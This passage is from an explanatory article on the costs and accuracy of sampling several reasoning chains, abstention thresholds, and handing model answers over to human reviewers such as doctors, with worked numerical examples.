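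Deliberately collecting critical cases takes less work if someone can recognize them before the answer is known. If no one can, the operator has to set the threshold for all questions as if each might be critical, so the model abstains far more often.

### Several samples and human review

Sampling several chains and comparing their answers can raise reliability. If each chain had an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the errors were independent, a majority vote of 13 chains would be right more than 99% of the time. At 1,000 tokens per chain and a price of 0.00005 per token, the 12 extra chains cost 0.60. They add about 19 percentage points of accuracy, which is worth 0.19 when $K = 0$ and 19 when $K = 99$.

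Real errors aren't independent. If the 80% means that the model always gets four questions in five right and always gets the fifth wrong, voting changes nothing. Zellinger and Thomson raise this objection to a measure that treats repeated attempts at one question as independent. Most cases lie between fully independent errors and fully repeated ones, and longer thinking can move them toward independence by making the most common answer right more often while individual answers vary.

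Disagreement between chains is also a reason to abstain, though a mistake that most chains share looks like agreement. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) weights each chain's answer by a quality score and uses conformal calibration to set the threshold for abstaining. This calibration limits confident errors whatever score the developer picks, but abstaining makes the remaining answers more accurate only if the score separates good chains from bad ones.

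When a question needs an answer from someone, the alternative to the model's answer is a person's. If that person is right with probability $h$ and the handover costs $H$, the model should answer when

$$p > h - \frac{H}{1+K}.$$

If $K = 99$, the doctor is right 97% of the time, and handing over carries a penalty of 2, the threshold for answering is 95%. It was 99% in the earlier table, which assumed that abstaining was harmless. When stakes are high, the penalty for using the doctor's time has almost no effect on the threshold, and the decision depends on whether the model or the doctor is more likely to be right.

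Human review helps most if the model passes on the questions it would get wrong. Suppose the model is wrong on ten of 100 questions and passes 20 to a reviewer, who gets one wrong. If the model picks the 20 at random, they include two of its errors on average, and nine errors remain in total. If it picks well enough to include eight, three remain. In Zellinger and Thomson's tests of passing questions from a smaller model to a larger one, Llama 3.1 405B was the best first model. It was less accurate alone than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at recognizing its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its results look slightly better.

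The reviewer's errors matter too. Questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people, so a doctor who is right 97% of the time overall may do worse on the cases the model hands over. According to the survey by Wang, Yu and colleagues, a reasoning model's mistakes can also be harder to spot because its explanations are well organized and persuasive. A reviewer who reaches a verdict before reading the model's reasoning is less likely to be swayed by a wrong explanation.
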